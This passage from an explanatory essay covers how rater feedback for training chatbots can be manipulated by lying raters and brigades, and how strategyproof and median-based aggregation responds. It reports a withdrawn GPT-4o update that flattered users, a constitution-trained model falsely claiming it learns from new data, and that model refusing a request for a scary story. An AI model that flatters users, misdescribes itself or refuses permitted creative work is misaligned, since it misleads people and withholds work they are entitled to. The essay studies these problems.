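A rule is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. By a classic theorem of voting theory, a strategyproof rule that always gives a definite answer must either follow one fixed voter or choose between the same two options every time. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, as a result, a strategyproof way of training on *k* raters achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/*k* of the benefit that the best model would bring them.

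Averaging can be just as bad when someone lies. In another of their examples, one rater falsely claims an extreme preference for a quality that no rater cares about. The claim outweighs all the others and leads to a model that is nearly worthless to everyone else. Limiting how far one account can pull the result, as Tournesol does, would address this exaggeration.

The proposed compromise is an algorithm that estimates how much weight each rater gives to each quality, takes the median weight for each quality, and assumes the worst case to account for uncertainty in its estimates. As with star ratings, the median holds up well only when the brigade is smaller than the group of honest raters.

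A rater can still gain a little by lying under this rule, but the possible gain shrinks as each person supplies more comparisons. The proof assumes that a rater's preferences are a weighted sum of known qualities, and that a model can raise or lower each quality independently of the others. Every rater must also judge many response pairs that the developer chose, so the method suits hired raters better than people who occasionally click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. If the number of raters doubles, each must supply about four times as many comparisons to keep the same guarantee on the model's quality.

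The strategyproofness guarantee covers one rater at a time and doesn't extend to a coalition. It also concerns only lying, and many brigades are sincere. Fifty members of a chat group who truly want a chatbot to praise their candidate can rate honestly under a strategyproof rule and still be overrepresented. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the raters represent the population, an assumption that a brigade violates. They also mention methods designed for cases where hostile people have corrupted a fixed share of the ratings. These methods come closer to addressing brigading, but they require the developer to know roughly how large the brigade could be.

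### When raters agree on something false

Even a perfect defense against brigading would not correct mistakes that raters share. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and bridging might not have prevented the problem. People on both sides of a divide enjoy flattery, and a chatbot can tell each of them that they are right. Because their approval doesn't depend on their views, a bridging-based reward model would count it as evidence of quality.

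In a milder case, participants backed the idea that an AI should learn from its mistakes and improve, and it became a rule in the public constitution. When the researchers asked the resulting model whether it could learn new things, it answered "Absolutely!" and said that it got smarter with more data. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution correctly said that it did not change in response to new information. The public constitution also had a seemingly harmless rule favoring the least scary response, and the public model refused a request for a very scary story, which the other model wrote.

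Agreement works better for choosing standards than for settling facts. Participants also supported rules about sticking to facts and avoiding misinformation, without having to vote on particular facts such as whether astronauts reached the moon. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to take a view. Huang and colleagues chose these examples to highlight differences between the models, so the examples don't show how often either model would respond this way. The researchers also warn that people can agree on a general principle and still disagree about how to apply it. Such disagreements would lead users to rate a chatbot's answers differently.

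### Safety concerns that only a few people share

Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a common medicine. A thousand people rate the answer, 500 from each of two camps, and all approve except ten pharmacists in each camp. Support is 98 percent in each camp and the Polis score is 0.96, as high as that of the most popular statement in the constitution project. The pharmacists are right, but they are too few and too scattered to form a group that could veto the answer. Training for the worst-off group wouldn't account for their objection either, unless the algorithm recognized them as a group.

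*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the collective constitution as a kind of majority rule. The score protects a minority that Polis recognizes as an opinion group, but smaller minorities are largely subject to majority rule. One of the researchers' starting statements was that an AI should not act as if it were giving official medical or legal advice. The public constitution has no such rule, although Anthropic's has several. The public constitution also lacks Anthropic's rule about what would be suitable for children. Participants may have found a ban on professional advice unhelpful, and they may have been right, but few of them would have known how often such advice goes wrong.

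Some minority concerns found broad support. Rules about being accessible to people with disabilities had enough support to enter the constitution, but a statement that the AI should "prioritize the needs of marginalized communities" is not among its 75 rules. Voters apparently accept a minority's request more readily when it doesn't ask them to put that minority first.

A developer can avoid this problem by not using user votes to judge safety. OpenAI already trains on separate signals for correctness and safety alongside user approval. If a user gives a thumbs-down and reports that a drug dose is wrong, a pharmacist could check the claim regardless of how many people had made it. A brigade could still waste the pharmacist's time with a thousand false reports, but the number of reports would not affect what the chatbot learned about the dose.
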